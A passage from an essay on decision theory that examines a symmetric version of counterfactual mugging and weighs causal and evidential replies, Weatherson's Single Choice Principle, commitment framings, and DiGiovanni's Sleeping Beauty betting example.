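A reader in an online discussion of the mugging proposed a symmetric version, in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. After tails, it then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after heads. After heads, it gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after tails. With a perfect predictor, the four possible plans turn out like this:

| Plan | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
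|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 |

This gives the critic a new argument:

1. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 more than someone who always refuses, however the coin lands.
2. It counts against a theory if it leads an agent to a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another she could have followed.
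3. Sophisticated choice leads her to refuse either way.
4. So the symmetric mugging counts against sophisticated choice.

In this game the payer gets the prize whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the replies that worked in the original game fail. The refuser cannot say that the coin has already ruled out the payer's prize. She also cannot restrict the comparison to people who hear the request after tails, because the payers among them are now $9,900 richer than the refusers. The critic therefore does not need to average over outcomes that the agent knows did not happen.

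The third premise depends on her static rule. A causal agent after tails cannot affect what she would have done after heads, or what the predictor has concluded about it. If she would have paid after heads, refusing now gets her $10,000 and paying gets her $9,900. If she would have refused, she gets $0 by refusing now and loses $100 by paying. Refusing is $100 better in both cases, so she refuses. She would refuse after heads for the same reason, so she gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. She is in a prisoner's dilemma with the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

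An evidential agent also considers what her choice indicates about the choice she would have made on the other side. After tails, let r₁ be her probability that she would have paid after heads, given that she pays now, and let r₀ be the same probability given that she refuses. Then

pay: r₁ × $10,000 − $100

refuse: r₀ × $10,000

She should pay if r₁ − r₀ is more than 0.01. If she expects to reason the same way whichever side comes up, the difference will be much larger than that. She can therefore predict that she will pay either way, adopt that plan and collect $9,900. She does this by backward induction with her updated beliefs, considering only money she can still receive.

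Someone in the discussion objected that heads and tails are different observations, so her two choices need not match. Another compared her to two identical prisoners in cells with different-coloured walls, who would presumably still choose alike. A larger difference could weaken the link between her choices. If the predictor asked for $200 after tails but only $100 after heads, she would pay after tails only if r₁ − r₀ were above 0.02. And if she were already certain what she would have done after heads, she would learn nothing about it by paying now, so she would refuse.

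The symmetric mugging is therefore a serious problem for sophisticated choice combined with causal expected utility. A causal agent with stable preferences who foresees the whole game still ends up with nothing, when she could have had $9,900 however the coin landed. This is a problem even though she can say, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards a choice that would have cost her money. Her static rule is at fault, since an evidential agent who plans in the same way avoids the loss.

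One participant thought that the symmetric game also supported paying in the original game, because it showed that an agent cannot always ignore her counterfactual selves. But an agent might care about what a counterfactual self would have done without caring about what that self would have received. In the symmetric game, the choice she would have made after heads affects her own payment after tails. In the original game, only the person she would have been after heads could have gained from her paying. An evidential agent can therefore pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original without making an exception to her rule.

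### Does a plan's earlier value still count?

The other arguments against refusing all require the disputed premise that the ex ante value of a plan gives the agent a reason to carry it out after the coin has landed. Without that premise, she has no reason to count the winnings of people whose coins landed heads, to judge her theory from before the toss, or to regard the missing $4,950 as a loss. She can accept that the plan's value gave her a reason to bind herself while she could. Critics need to show how it follows that she has a reason to pay after tails.

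The philosopher Brian Weatherson has proposed a Single Choice Principle that might seem to provide one. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, the principle applies when the agent has only one real choice. If it is rational for her to decide in advance to do X at a certain point, then doing X must be rational when she gets there. The idea is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails. What should I do?" are the same question.

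The principle implies that if planning to pay is rational before the toss, paying is rational after tails. It also implies that if refusing is rational after tails, planning to pay was not rational, which is what a sophisticated agent concludes. The principle requires the two answers to agree but does not settle which is right. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* also disputes that the questions are the same, because the earlier one may concern a whole gamble and the later one only a part of it. Weatherson himself notes that breaking the principle does not expose anyone to a sure loss.

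The critic also gets no support from the principle that an agent who can rationally choose a plan should be able to carry it out rationally. Schwarz considers this principle for agents who receive no relevant information between their choices, but the mugged agent learns how the coin landed before she acts.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has argued more directly for the disputed premise. He distinguishes a decision point, which consists of an agent's current beliefs and options, from a decision problem, in which we can test how well different ways of choosing do on average. He thinks we should compare theories by their results in whole problems, provided the agent's beliefs match what actually happens in them. By that standard, paying the mugger is better. He also rejects the suggestion that the two sides are answering different questions, one about acts and the other about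 policies. In his view, an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set those decisions against one another.

This explains why someone might care about her earlier ranking, but it does not show that she must. Demski himself allows an agent to refuse if she wants money in the real world and not in some other one. Her values then depend partly on how the coin lands. A sophisticated agent can say that this describes her well, because she has no use for a prize in a world where the coin landed heads.

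*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to keep the practical benefits of paying without claiming that paying after tails is rational. LessWrong is the online forum where Nesov and Dai published their proposals. The article suggests making a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose a predictor will threaten to reveal an embarrassing secret only if it expects you to pay $100 to stop it. If you have committed never to pay, it won't make the threat. The article treats the study of such commitments as separate from decision theory, which would still determine what is rational when the moment comes.

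A sophisticated agent can accept much of this. If making the commitment changes how she will act, it is a binding act, and she should make it when she expects to gain. The article argues that people can do something similar when they decide at night to get up early, but treats how strong such commitments are as an empirical question. It also calls making the great commitment tautologically good, which is too strong. The commitment's value depends on when she makes it, as with a contract to pay the mugger, and on which predictors she is likely to meet. The article's author does not favour this framing either, and thinks it fails because nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysical questions.

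DiGiovanni thinks that an agent who can commit before the toss should commit to paying, but that one who is "born into" the problem after tails should refuse. He defends this view even in a case where updating leads to a certain loss, using an example adapted from Briggs. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. They then put her to sleep, and wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. She cannot tell the wakings apart. At each one, they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

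The first bet is worth $1.50 to her in advance. When she wakes, one common view is that she should give heads a probability of only 1/3, because tails produces more wakings. If she is an evidential agent, she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings after tails, so she values the second bet at

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 = about $1.67.

She accepts every bet and ends up $2 poorer whichever way the coin landed. If it landed heads, she wins $17 and loses $19. If it landed tails, she loses $14 and wins $12.

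DiGiovanni says that Beauty should commit herself on Sunday to take only the first bet, if she can. If she cannot, he sees no mistake in accepting the second bet when she wakes, since her evidence then favours it. On this view, the combined loss does not show that either choice was wrong. The reply is consistent, but a critic who thinks that a foreseeable loss however the coin lands must reveal a mistake somewhere will find it no more convincing here than in the symmetric mugging.

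He recognises that some people may hold, as a basic principle, that every decision should be optimal from some earlier standpoint, and he does not claim he can prove them wrong. But he sees no reason to accept this principle, because the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. He starts instead from the view that an agent should maximise expected value by her updated beliefs, which appeals to him independently of any argument about bets. The original mugging gives a refuser no reason to change her mind unless she already accepts the critic's principle.

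Dai pressed DiGiovanni on this in the comments. Suppose someone resolves today that if he ever becomes convinced that updating is a mistake, he will go back to today's beliefs. If that happens, he might think that he would have made the same resolution at 15 had he known about the problem, and that only a historical accident prevented it. Why not act as if he had made it then? DiGiovanni replied that not doing so would be a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor, which is not his own perspective. The mugged agent can say the same in Nesov's version, since she had never considered the game before the coin landed.
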